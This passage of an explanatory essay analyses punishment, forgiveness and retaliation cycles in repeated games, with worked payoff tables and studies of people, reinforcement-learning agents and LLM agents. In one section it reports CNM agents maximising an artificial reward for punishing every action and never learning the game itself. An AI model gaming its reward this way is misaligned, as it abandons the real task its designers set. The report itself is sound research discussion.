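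One of the published explanations contains the fixed-trait error. A Gemini model was playing against generous tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and forgives a tenth of its opponent's defections. In the fourth round, Gemini defected. Its explanation cited the opponent's two defections and one cooperation so far, and included the phrase "especially since the opponent seems likely to defect as well". Generous tit-for-tat defects only in reply to a defection, so its two defections must have been replies to Gemini's defections in the first two rounds, which the explanation doesn't mention. This is a single example, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its move, so it shows only that the error can occur.

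The same tournaments give some support to suspicion. One entrant, a conventional program called Bayesian, assigned probabilities to four opponent types (tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperate and always defect) and played the best response to the most likely one. In the tournament that added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Bayesian returned to cooperation only 3.6% of the time after an opponent had exploited it, compared with 62.6% for Claude. Bayesian finished joint first in that tournament, and in an earlier one it had spread to 7 of the 24 places, more than any other entrant. However, the conditions favoured an agent that never gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt, because matches were short, averaging about nine rounds, and all the players saw each other's moves correctly.

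A second kind of experiment changes the opponent's strategy mid-game and measures how quickly the player adjusts. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, September 2025) reported that a language model needed 3.7 rounds to recover from such a switch and people needed 5.4. These numbers deserve little weight because only ten people took part, and the same paper concludes elsewhere that language models adapt more slowly than people. The payoffs also look wrong. The model reportedly cooperated in 81.4% of its moves against an unchanging opponent and earned 4.25 points per round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that cooperates this often can average at most 3.37, unless the two figures cover different rounds.

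Even if the result were reliable, it would show only how quickly an agent updates its description of an opponent, because the experimenters decided when the opponent changed, regardless of how the player behaved. An agent could pass the test easily and still fail to foresee that its own punishment will provoke retaliation.

### Describing an opponent and predicting its reaction

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (December 2025) trained classifiers on simulated games to recognise four strategies, then used them to label the play of language models. The four were always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay lose-shift, which repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. When 5% of moves in the simulated games were altered at random, the best classifier was still right about 94% of the time. This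 is evidence that software can recognise a strategy from a noisy record, but the experiment did not test whether language models can.

Many records also fit more than one strategy. The language models' games lasted ten rounds, and Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that a short game may not contain enough evidence to tell the strategies apart. They therefore added every other strategy label consistent with the moves.

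The extreme case is ten rounds of mutual cooperation, which would look the same whether B was playing always cooperate, tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift or grim trigger. Suppose A misreads B's cooperation in round ten as defection, defects once to punish B, then goes back to cooperating. The table shows B's four moves after A's defection, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| B's strategy | A defects once | A defects twice in a row |
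|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C C | C C C C |
| Tit-for-tat | D C C C | D D C C |
| Win-stay lose-shift | D D D D | D C C C |
| Grim trigger | D D D D | D D D D |

Win-stay lose-shift gives the least intuitive result. After A's single defection, B earns 0 and switches to defecting. A has returned to cooperation by then, so B earns 5 and keeps defecting. If A defects for a second round, B earns only 1 and switches back, and cooperation resumes. A could not predict this from the first ten rounds, because A never defected in them.

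The difference may matter in practice, because win-stay lose-shift was the most common label for GPT-4o (34.1%) and Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) among the games that Huynh and colleagues could label with confidence. Those models are now old, and the researchers often gave the agents a cooperative or selfish personality. But if an agent does play this way, a punisher that stops after one round could be exploited by a partner that had done nothing wrong before it was punished.

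## Choosing how hard and how long to punish

An agent that decides to punish must also choose how severely to punish and when to stop. Tit-for-tat answers each defection with exactly one defection. Two agents that both follow this rule cannot recover from a single mistake, even though the response seems proportionate.

### One error between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In round 3, A means to cooperate but defects because of an execution error.

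| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | C | D (error) | C | D | C |
| B's move | C | C | C | D | C | D |
| A's points | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B's points | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Each agent copies the other's last move, so the defection passes back and forth and both average 2.5 points instead of 3.

A second error can end this cycle or make it worse. If the agent due to defect cooperates by accident, cooperation resumes. If the agent due to cooperate defects by accident, both agents keep defecting until there is a third error. *Include noise*, a page in the documentation of Axelrod, a software library for running such tournaments, shows a pair that alternates for four rounds and then falls into mutual defection.

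To find the long-run average, suppose that each move goes wrong with probability ε. A round has four possible outcomes (A's move comes first), and the chance of each depends only on the outcome of the round before. This makes the game a four-state Markov chain:

| This round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| CD | ε(1 − ε) | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
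| DC | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DD | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

Every row and every column adds up to 1. A chain with this property spends equal time in each state in the long run, so each agent averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points. This average does not depend on ε, so it is the same for any steady error rate below one half, however small. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, likewise found that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

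The error rate only determines how quickly the decline happens. The chance that an agent defects in round n is (1 − (1 − 2ε)ⁿ)/2, which gives these expected payoffs:

| Round | 1% errors | 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.90 | 2.99 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.25 | 2.38 |

Two tit-for-tat agents can therefore look fine in a short test even though they would do badly over a year. Perception errors have the same effect, because an agent that misreads its partner's move makes the wrong move in the next round.

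Grim trigger does much worse. With a 1% error rate, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average. After that, each agent earns about 1.03 points per round, and the extra 0.03 comes from accidental cooperation.

### Forgiving at random

Generous tit-for-tat is tit-for-tat except that it cooperates with probability q after the partner defects. Molander showed that some unconditional generosity repairs tit-for-tat without exposing the agent to exploitation.

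How generous the agent can be depends on what a partner could gain by defecting on purpose. Ignoring errors and discounting, there are two simple plans to check:

1. The partner defects in every round. It gets 5 when the agent forgives and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4q. This is no better than steady cooperation, which pays 3, as long as q is at most 1/2.
2. The partner alternates between defecting and cooperating. It gets 5 when it defects, and then 3 if the agent forgives or 0 if it doesn't, for an average of (5 + 3q)/2. This is no better than cooperation as long as q is at most 1/3.

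The limit is therefore 1/3. The limit is lower for an impatient partner, because the punishment comes a round after the gain. With a discount factor of γ, it becomes 1 − 2/(3γ). That is 0.26 at γ = 0.9 and zero at γ = 2/3, where even ordinary tit-for-tat only just deters defection.

| Chance of forgiving | Two such agents with 1% errors | A partner that alternates | A partner that always defects |
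|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.91 | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| 1/3 | 2.97 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| 1/2 | 2.98 | 3.25 | 3.00 |

A little generosity provides most of the benefit. Forgiving one defection in ten recovers 0.66 of the 0.75 points lost to noise, while raising the forgiveness rate from 1/3 to 1/2 adds only 0.01 and makes the agent worth exploiting. A designer who is unsure of the partner's payoffs or patience should therefore keep the rate well below the level at which exploitation pays off.

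People also respond well to generosity. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that noise reduced people's cooperation with a partner that followed strict tit-for-tat, and that a more generous partner helped overcome this effect.

### Accepting a deserved punishment

Generous tit-for-tat forgives accidents and deliberate defections alike. Contrite tit-for-tat distinguishes them by tracking whether each agent is in good standing. An agent loses good standing by defecting against a partner in good standing, and regains it by cooperating. An agent using this strategy defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not.

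If A defects by accident in round 3, it loses its good standing. In round 4, B defects, as tit-for-tat would, and A cooperates. In round 5, A doesn't retaliate, because B's defection was justified, and both agents cooperate again. Each has lost 1 point in total. A partner that defects on purpose gains no more than it would against tit-for-tat, because contrite tit-for-tat punishes it in exactly the same way.

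Contrition works only if A knows that it made a mistake. If A cooperated and B misread the move, each agent believes that it is in good standing. Each therefore sees the other's punishment as unprovoked, and the pair behaves like two tit-for-tat players. Contrition would help the backup agents if B's disk failed and B's log recorded the failure, but not if the receipt got lost on the way to A.

### Waiting for a second defection

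Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. A single error of either type provokes no retaliation, so no cycle starts. But a partner that defects in every other round never triggers a punishment. It averages 4 points a round, while tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5.

Axelrod calculated that tit-for-two-tats would have won his first tournament. It competed in the second and finished well below tit-for-tat because other programs exploited its leniency.

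### Repeating what works

Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, changes its move only after earning 1 or 0. Suppose two agents using it are cooperating and A defects by accident. A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. The pair recovers just as quickly from a perception error.

Only the victim, B, loses points. Over the two rounds, A earns 5 + 1 = 6, the same as if it had cooperated, and B earns 1. At these payoffs, the strategy therefore doesn't punish a defector if there is no discounting, and with any discounting the defector gains. Against a partner that defects in every round, win-stay lose-shift averages 0.5 points per round and the partner averages 3. The strategy can also exploit a partner that always cooperates, because after defecting by accident it earns 5 and keeps defecting until another error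 interrupts it.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, nevertheless found that Pavlov did unexpectedly well in simulations of evolving populations. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or Win-stay, Lose-shift?*, simulated competition between always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and Pavlov, with occasional wrong moves. Pavlov took over when the benefit of cooperation was above a critical value, and always defect took over below it. Tit-for-tat never won, but its presence lowered the critical value. This fits the arithmetic above, since one round of mutual defection is a serious punishment only when the cooperation it replaces is worth a lot.

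### Comparing the remedies

The table shows each agent's long-run average payoff when it plays a copy of itself and one move or observation in a hundred goes wrong. The last column shows the average payoff, without errors, for a partner that defects either every round or every other round, whichever gives it more. That partner would average 3 if it always cooperated.

| Strategy | Execution errors | Perception errors | Defecting partner's average |
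|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 2.97 | 2.98 | 3.0 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 2.99 | 3.00 | 4.0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.95 | 3.0 |

Leniency limits retaliation cycles but invites exploitation. Only contrite tit-for-tat avoids this trade-off, because it uses information about who made the mistake. Timmermans (2021) similarly concluded in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* that the strategies that perform best under noise forgive as much as possible, which makes them easier to exploit.

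The choice also depends on which agents the strategy will meet. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly when they had adapted, and Pavlov was not robust. The study tested only errors in carrying out a choice, so its results don't support using contrition where observations are unreliable.

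### What people do when moves go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) studied how people handle the same problem. In their experiment, 384 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas over a computer network with a series of anonymous partners. Each player could give up 2 points so that the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. After every round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so matches averaged about eight rounds.

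In the main sessions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when their own move had been reversed but saw only their partner's final move, so they couldn't tell an accident from a deliberate defection. In further sessions where the benefit was 8, the error rate was 1/16 or zero.

Players were much more patient when they knew that errors could happen. With the benefit of 8, they cooperated after a partner's first defection 42% of the time without errors, 77% with an error rate of 1/16 and 66% with an error rate of 1/8. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake.

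Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which of 20 strategies best described the players' moves. With a benefit of 8 and an error rate of 1/8, the most common were always defect (23%) and tit-for-two-tats (20%). The next most common were a version of tit-for-two-tats that punishes twice after two defections (12%) and a lenient grim trigger that waits for three consecutive rounds with a defection by either player (11%). Only 7% played tit-for-tat. With an error rate of 1/16, about two-thirds waited for two or three defections in a row and then punished once. The study found no good evidence that anyone played win-stay lose-shift, even with the benefit of 8, where it is an equilibrium. The list didn't include contrite tit-for-tat, so the study can't show whether people used it.

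The researchers simulated each strategy against the estimated mix of strategies in each session to see which ones scored well. The table gives points per match with an error rate of 1/8. "Waits" means the strategy tolerates a first defection, and "returns" means it can go back to cooperating after punishing.

| Strategy | Waits | Returns | Benefit 3 | Benefit 4 | Benefit 5 | Benefit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
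| Tit-for-two-tats | Yes | Yes | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Grim, after three rounds | Yes | No | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Tit-for-tat | No | Yes | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Grim trigger | No | No | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | No | Yes | 0.72 | 6.34 | 12.05 | 25.36 |
| Always defect | No | No | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |

When the benefit was 8, tit-for-two-tats earned the most of the strategies that people used, with tit-for-tat only 2% behind. Strategies that were neither lenient nor forgiving, such as ordinary grim trigger, earned much less. When the benefit was 3, cooperation gained players little, and the order was almost reversed. Leniency is therefore a good policy when there is a lot to gain from cooperation, but not in general. Win-stay lose-shift did badly throughout, probably because many players in the sessions always defected.

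The short matches obscure some of the differences between strategies. At this error rate, accidents alone would make the lenient grim trigger defect permanently after about 100 rounds, which matters little in an eight-round match. Tit-for-tat also has little time to fall to its long-run average.

Tit-for-two-tats also depended for its success on players not trying hard to exploit it. Fudenberg and colleagues found that alternating between defection and cooperation can beat it at every benefit level, but hardly anyone played that way. A program that learns by trial and error may well learn this strategy, so the result is weaker evidence about software than about people. The main experiment looks solid. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, a successful one by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

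Noise can also make leniency harder to exploit. One lenient form of grim trigger punishes only after two consecutive rounds with a defection. Without errors, a partner can defect once without being punished, so the strategy isn't an equilibrium. With errors, a partner that does this risks losing cooperation permanently, because an accidental defection in the next round would trigger the punishment. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that, with the benefit of 8, the strategy is an equilibrium for error rates between 3.3% and 27.8%.

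### How many rounds are enough

An agent can punish for a set number of rounds and then return to cooperation, as amTFT does, instead of reacting to each of its partner's moves.

Suppose both agents see the same defection and respond by defecting for k rounds. With the usual payoffs, the defector gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 in each round of punishment. The punishment deters defection if γ + γ² + … + γᵏ is at least 1. The table shows how patient the partner has to be for the punishment to deter it, and what two such agents earn when 1% of moves go wrong.

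| Rounds of punishment | Smallest γ at which it deters | Average with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.95 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.66 |
| Permanent | 0.50 | 1.03 |

Punishing for three rounds deters nearly as much defection as grim trigger and does a small fraction of the harm. Longer punishments deter almost no additional agents and make every mistake more harmful.

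However, a fixed length works only if both agents know when the punishment began. Suppose that both use two rounds and B misreads A's cooperation as defection:

1. B defects while A cooperates. A sees an unprovoked defection and prepares its own two rounds.
2. Both defect, B in its second round of punishment and A in its first.
3. B has finished and cooperates, but A is in its second round and defects. B sees an unprovoked defection, and the sequence starts again.

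Each agent earns 0, 1 and 5 points in some order, an average of 2 per round, which is less than the 2.5 from alternating tit-for-tat. Both agents stop punishing when they planned to, but one punishment always ends a round after the other. B could prevent this cycle by telling A when its punishment will end, or by ignoring any defection in the first round after its punishment. The second option needs no communication, but it lets a dishonest partner defect once without being punished after each punishment ends.

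### When each side overestimates the harm

So far, every defection has been equally severe. When agents can choose how much harm to do, a small bias in how they measure that harm can turn a retaliation cycle into escalation.

If each agent perceives the harm it suffers as m times its true size and repays a share r of what it perceives, each reply is rm times as harmful as the one before. If both agents overestimate harm by 20% and repay in full, each believes it is only getting even, but the tenth reply is 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times as harmful as the original act.

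| Share repaid | Size of each reply relative to the last | Harm after ten replies | Total harm if the cycle continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.20 | 6.2 | No limit |
| 83% | 1.00 | 1.0 | No limit |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.66 | 25 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.006 | 2.5 |

(The original harm is 1, and the totals include it.)

Repaying 80% makes each reply smaller than the last, but so slowly that the total harm eventually comes to 25 times the original. Repaying half brings the total down to 2.5 times. A designer who only checks that replies get smaller could therefore approve a very harmful mechanism.

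One agent can stop the escalation alone, but it has to allow for its partner's bias as well as its own. If A and B both overestimate harm by 20% and B repays in full, A's replies must do less than 83% (1/1.2) of the harm that A actually suffered. That is less than 69% (1/1.2²) of the harm A perceives.

Escalation can occur even without bias. Suppose each agent is equally likely to perceive a harm as 0.5 or 1.5 times its true size, and inflicts the harm it perceives in return. The average harm stays constant, but after ten replies the harm is smaller than the original in 83% of cases and at least 19 times larger in about 1%. A handful of trial runs would probably miss these large escalations.

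### Evidence of such a bias in people

In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) measured this sort of bias directly. In each of six pairs, both people rested a finger under a small lever and took turns pressing on the other's finger. A motor started the exchange with a force of 0.25 newtons. The researchers told each person to press exactly as hard as the other just had, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn, and by 3.2 newtons over eight turns.

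In a further experiment, 12 people were tested alone. A motor pressed on one finger, and the person then tried to reproduce the force. People pressed too hard when they pushed directly with the other hand, but were much more accurate when they controlled the motor with a joystick. Shergill and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts the sensation caused by the body's own movements and reduces it by about half, so a person's own push feels weaker than an identical push from someone else.

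Software has no such sensory system, so there is no reason to expect a figure near 38% in a program. Even in people, the bias largely disappeared when they applied the force through a device instead of directly by hand. The sample was also very small, at six pairs, and the participants had been told to match a force and were not retaliating for a wrong.

The same escalation can occur between any agents that measure the harm they suffer differently from the harm they cause. Suppose that when B refuses one of A's files, A records 1.2 units of harm, for the lost copy and the work of finding another host. When A refuses one of B's files, it records only the lost copy, as 1 unit. To repay the harm it recorded, A has to refuse 1.2 files for every file that B refused. If B measures harm in the same way, each reply will be 20% larger than the last, without a mistake in either program. This is easier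 to correct in software than in people, because a designer can make the agent use the same formula for the harm it suffers and the harm it causes. LLM agents may have learned from human text to overstate their own losses, but Shergill and colleagues' experiment isn't evidence of that, because the bias they found comes from touch.

### Choosing between a cap, an end date and a falling response

A cap on the size of a reply is most useful when agents can do severe or irreversible harm, because it works even if the designer doesn't know how large the bias is. But it doesn't end the conflict. If each reply is 20% larger than the last, starting from one refused file, and neither agent may refuse more than three, the two reach the limit on the seventh reply and stay there. A cap can also make punishment too weak to deter defection, because a partner may gain more from defecting than the largest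 allowed punishment takes away.

A fixed end date suits agents that share a record of when the punishment started, as Green and Porter's firms do when they all see the same price. It is also the natural choice when the agent can't vary the severity, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The punishment should last just long enough to outweigh the gain from defecting, with some margin for error.

When agents keep separate logs and can't agree on who started the conflict, it is better for each retaliation to do less harm than the last. The cycle then fades out without either agent having to admit a mistake.

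A reply that does less harm than the defection it punishes may be too weak to deter. It can still deter, however, because defection harms the victim more than it benefits the defector. Suppose that B gains 1 unit by refusing a file and A loses 2. If A's reply does k times the harm that A suffered, defecting raises B's expected punishment by 2k(d − f), where d is A's detection rate and f is its false-alarm rate. With a d of 0.9 and an f of 0.1, this exceeds B's gain when k is above 0.625. Any k between 0.625 and 1 therefore deters B and still makes each round of retaliation less harmful than the last, and a k near the lower end keeps the total harm below three times the original.

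When B's gain is nearly as large as A's harm, or the detector is poor, no value of k both deters B and keeps the conflict from growing. If A loses only 1.2 units, for example, deterring B would require k above 1.04, which is high enough to make the conflict grow. A could then impose one larger punishment with a cap and an end date, as long as B can see that it is a punishment and when it will stop. Otherwise, A should stop exchanging files with B for a while, or improve its detector before punishing anyone. Reducing punishment when it has no effect, as APC does, limits what A wastes on a partner that doesn't respond, but it doesn't make a weak punishment strong enough to deter.

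## Deciding who may punish

So far, the agent that suffers a defection has also judged it and carried out the punishment. This is easy to build, but the agent can judge only from its own records, and the agent it punishes knows whom to retaliate against. A designer can instead leave punishment to agents that had no part in the dispute (third-party punishment) or to a central program with authority over all the agents.

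The choice of who may punish affects accuracy as well as retaliation. Suppose a third agent, C, receives the logs of both backup agents. A's log shows a missing receipt and B's shows a stored file, so C can see that the accounts conflict, which neither A nor B could tell from its own log. C can then check whether B holds the file before anyone punishes B. If C sees only A's log, it will wrongly punish B, as A would have, even if C is neutral.

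### When people punish each other

The standard evidence on punishment by peers comes from public goods experiments with people. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens a round. Each token contributed to the common pool paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it cost the contributor a net 0.6 and gave the other three 1.2 in total. After seeing the contributions, members could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another member.

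Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups every round, so punishers could not benefit if the people they punished contributed more later. People still paid to punish others, mostly low contributors, and contributions rose. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives the human benchmark for final-round contributions as 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

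Punishment encourages contributions only if low contributors receive more of it than high contributors. A contributor loses 0.6 tokens for each token contributed, and each point of punishment takes away 3 tokens, so contributing is worthwhile only if each extra token contributed spares the contributor more than 0.2 points of punishment. If high and low contributors are punished equally, the punishment takes tokens from everybody without giving anybody a reason to contribute.

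Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter found in 2008 that this condition often fails. They ran a similar game in 16 cities, with the same four people staying together for ten rounds. In some cities, people punished high contributors as heavily as low ones, which the researchers called antisocial punishment. When punishment was available, average contributions ranged from about 6 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. One explanation is that free riders who lose tokens guess that a high contributor was responsible, and take revenge on high contributors in the next round.

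In the same year, Nikos Nikiforakis tested revenge by adding a stage in which people could punish those who had just punished them. People retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. If each retaliation were as large as the original punishment, taking 3 tokens from a free rider would cost 1.75 tokens on average instead of 1. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

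The loss of earnings is unsurprising, because this kind of punishment is expensive for both sides. If A pays 1 token to take 3 from B and B does the same to A, each has lost 4. Each member earns 12 more tokens in a round when everyone contributes fully than when no one contributes, so three such exchanges wipe out that gain for both A and B.

In an experiment published in 2012, Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner added noise to the public record of who had contributed. Groups played for 50 rounds, and one contribution in ten appeared as no contribution. With accurate records, stronger punishment led to higher earnings. With faulty records, punishment of ordinary strength left people worse off than no punishment, even in the long run, because they bore the losses from mistakes without getting much deterrence. Much stronger punishment brought earnings back to roughly the level without punishment,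 because the extra cooperation made up for the damage. This fits the earlier calculation that a larger fine is needed to deter anyone when detection is poor.

These results come from people, who may retaliate out of anger. Software can retaliate without anger. Tit-for-tat does so by rule, and a learning agent may learn that retaliating discourages others from punishing it. But a program need not retaliate at all, so the human experiments are better evidence about which incentives to check than about how often software will retaliate.

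### Direct and third-party punishment in learning agents

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) compared punishment by the injured party with punishment by bystanders. Five reinforcement-learning agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. Depending on the version, after each round the two players could punish each other, two uninvolved agents could each punish one of the players, or both. In some versions, agents also chose their partners using a public reputation score.

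An agent lost 10 points for punishing another, but got points back if the target had really defected. It got back 7 points in one version of the simulation and 12 in the other.

| | Punisher's net payoff, repaid 7 | Punisher's net payoff, repaid 12 | Target's payoff | Punisher's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target had defected | −3 | +2 | −3 | +2 |
| Target had cooperated | −10 | −10 | −3 | −3 |

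Direct punishment increased cooperation, especially when agents could also choose their partners. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment by the end of training, and using both produced the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. However, the agents earned significantly more in total with direct punishment alone.

Mistaken punishments may partly explain why combining the two kinds of punishment brought more cooperation but less reward. Each wrongful punishment takes a total of 13 points from the punisher and the target. To make the agents explore, the researchers kept a fifth of all punishment decisions random, even late in training. Half of those random decisions would be to punish, so a cooperator would face a 10% chance of punishment even from an agent that had learned to leave cooperators alone. The expected loss is 2.6 points in a game with two punishment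 decisions, and 5.2 points when both kinds of punishment are available and there are four. This doesn't explain why third-party punishment alone earned less than direct punishment, since the number of decisions is the same.

The experiment is weaker evidence about fairness than it might appear. Bystanders and players all saw both players' moves without error, so the bystanders had no better evidence than the players, whereas C would if it had both logs. More importantly, the simulation itself determined, without error, which punishments were just, and the agents only carried them out.

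With a reliable judge, the payments also determine how sure an agent must be before it punishes. At the higher rate of repayment, an agent gains 2 points if its target did defect and loses 10 if not, so punishing benefits it on average only if it is more than 10/12, or 83%, sure. A designer can raise this threshold by increasing the penalty for wrongful punishment, but only if there is a way to identify wrongful punishments afterwards.

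### Paying agents to punish

Punishers are repaid because each agent does better by leaving the punishing to others, which economists call the second-order free-rider problem. This problem may explain why Tang and colleagues had little success in Coins when they only added a punishing action to ordinary reinforcement learning. The agents never learned to punish effectively and kept taking each other's coins. Three more elaborate methods with the same action did better, and in one of them, where agents mix their rewards, the agents learned to leave each other's coins alone.

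Rewarding agents for punishing can produce the opposite failure. Tang and colleagues also tested CNM, a method meant to establish social norms through punishments the group agrees on. To encourage agents to enforce those norms, CNM gives them an artificial reward for punishing, on top of the points they earn in the game. In Coins, both CNM agents ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins. Tang and colleagues conclude that the agents were maximising the artificial reward and ignoring the game.

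Suppose that each punishment takes 1 point from the punisher and 1 point from the target, but earns the punisher an artificial reward of 2. The punisher gains 1 point overall, so punishment can become self-sustaining.

| | Reward used in training | Points in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents punish every action | 0 | −2 |
| One agent stops and the other continues | −1 for the one that stops | −1 for the one that stops |
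| Neither agent punishes | 0 | 0 |

When both agents punish, each receives 2 and loses 2 in training, so constant punishment scores no worse than no punishment. An agent that stops alone loses its artificial reward but is still penalized by the other. In the game itself, each agent loses 2 points per step to penalties, whether it picks up a coin or stands still. Agreement within the group doesn't prevent this, because two agents that punish everything agree with each other perfectly.

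Tang and colleagues ran CNM as a competitor to their own method, and two agents are very few for a method based on consensus, so the result doesn't show that CNM fails everywhere. Even so, a designer who can't verify an offence should not reward agents for punishing it. Dasgupta and Musolesi's higher rate of repayment also made punishing profitable, but only when the target had defected, and an agent that punished wrongly lost the full 10 points. Tang and colleagues' own method, APC, avoids the problem by fixing the rule for punishing in advance, so agents learn how to respond to fines but not whether to impose them.

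### How language models use the option

Researchers have also let LLM agents decide whether to punish each other. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025), seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose which of two groups to join. Members of only one group could spend tokens to reward or punish each other after seeing the contributions. Spending 1 token on a reward gave the target 1 token, while spending 1 on a punishment took 3 from the target.

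The setup follows a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, in which people came to prefer the group with sanctions, and 92.9% had joined it by the final periods. Most of the conventional language models did the same, while OpenAI's early reasoning models varied widely. Agents running o1-mini chose the sanctioning group only 28% of the time and contributed a quarter of their tokens or less 69% of the time.

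The reported earnings can also be used to estimate how much the agents lost through punishment. If agents contribute c tokens on average, the average payoff before sanctions is 40 + 0.6c. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so they don't change this average, but each punishment destroys 4 tokens. The average loss from punishment should therefore be 40 + 0.6c minus the agents' average earnings.

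| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Punishments per reward | Payoff before sanctions | Actual payoff | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 | 48.6 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0.50 | 48.9 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 43.2 | 39.8 | 3.4 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0.71 | 46.6 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
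| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 0.88 | 47.5 | 37.0 | 10.6 |

GPT-4o earned the most, although Llama contributed far more, because GPT-4o agents hardly ever punished. At high effort, o3-mini contributed a respectable amount and still ended up below the 40 tokens that seven complete free riders would have earned. (That figure comes from a single run. The others in the table are averages of five.)

All the models preferred rewards to punishments, whereas people imposed 1.66 punishments for every reward. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suspect that the models may not understand deterrence and may simply favour positive interactions. This preference could be a weakness against a determined free rider. But a mistaken reward costs the giver a token and provokes nobody, so habitual rewarding is much safer than habitual punishing when observations are unreliable.

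Vallinder and Hughes (2024) found in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that models also differ greatly in how often they punish. Twelve copies of a model played a donor game, in which one agent gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This process continued for ten generations. In one version, a donor could instead spend resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's.

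| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect of the option on average resources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Large fall |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Small rise |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Large rise |

Gemini agents punished in one of every seven encounters. Punishment reduced the agents' resources immediately and left them with less to give away in later rounds, when gifts would be doubled.

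The result for Claude looks like ideal deterrence, since agents almost never had to carry out the threat. They punished in 0.06% of encounters, or about four times in the roughly 7,200 encounters across five runs of ten generations, counting both games played in each generation. But the result may be partly luck. Without the punishment option, Claude societies became cooperative in the three runs where the first generation gave away at least 50% on average, and failed to in the two where it gave 44% and 47%. When such small differences at the start decide the outcome, five runs per condition can't reliably show that the threat was responsible for the result.

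### When language models punish contributors

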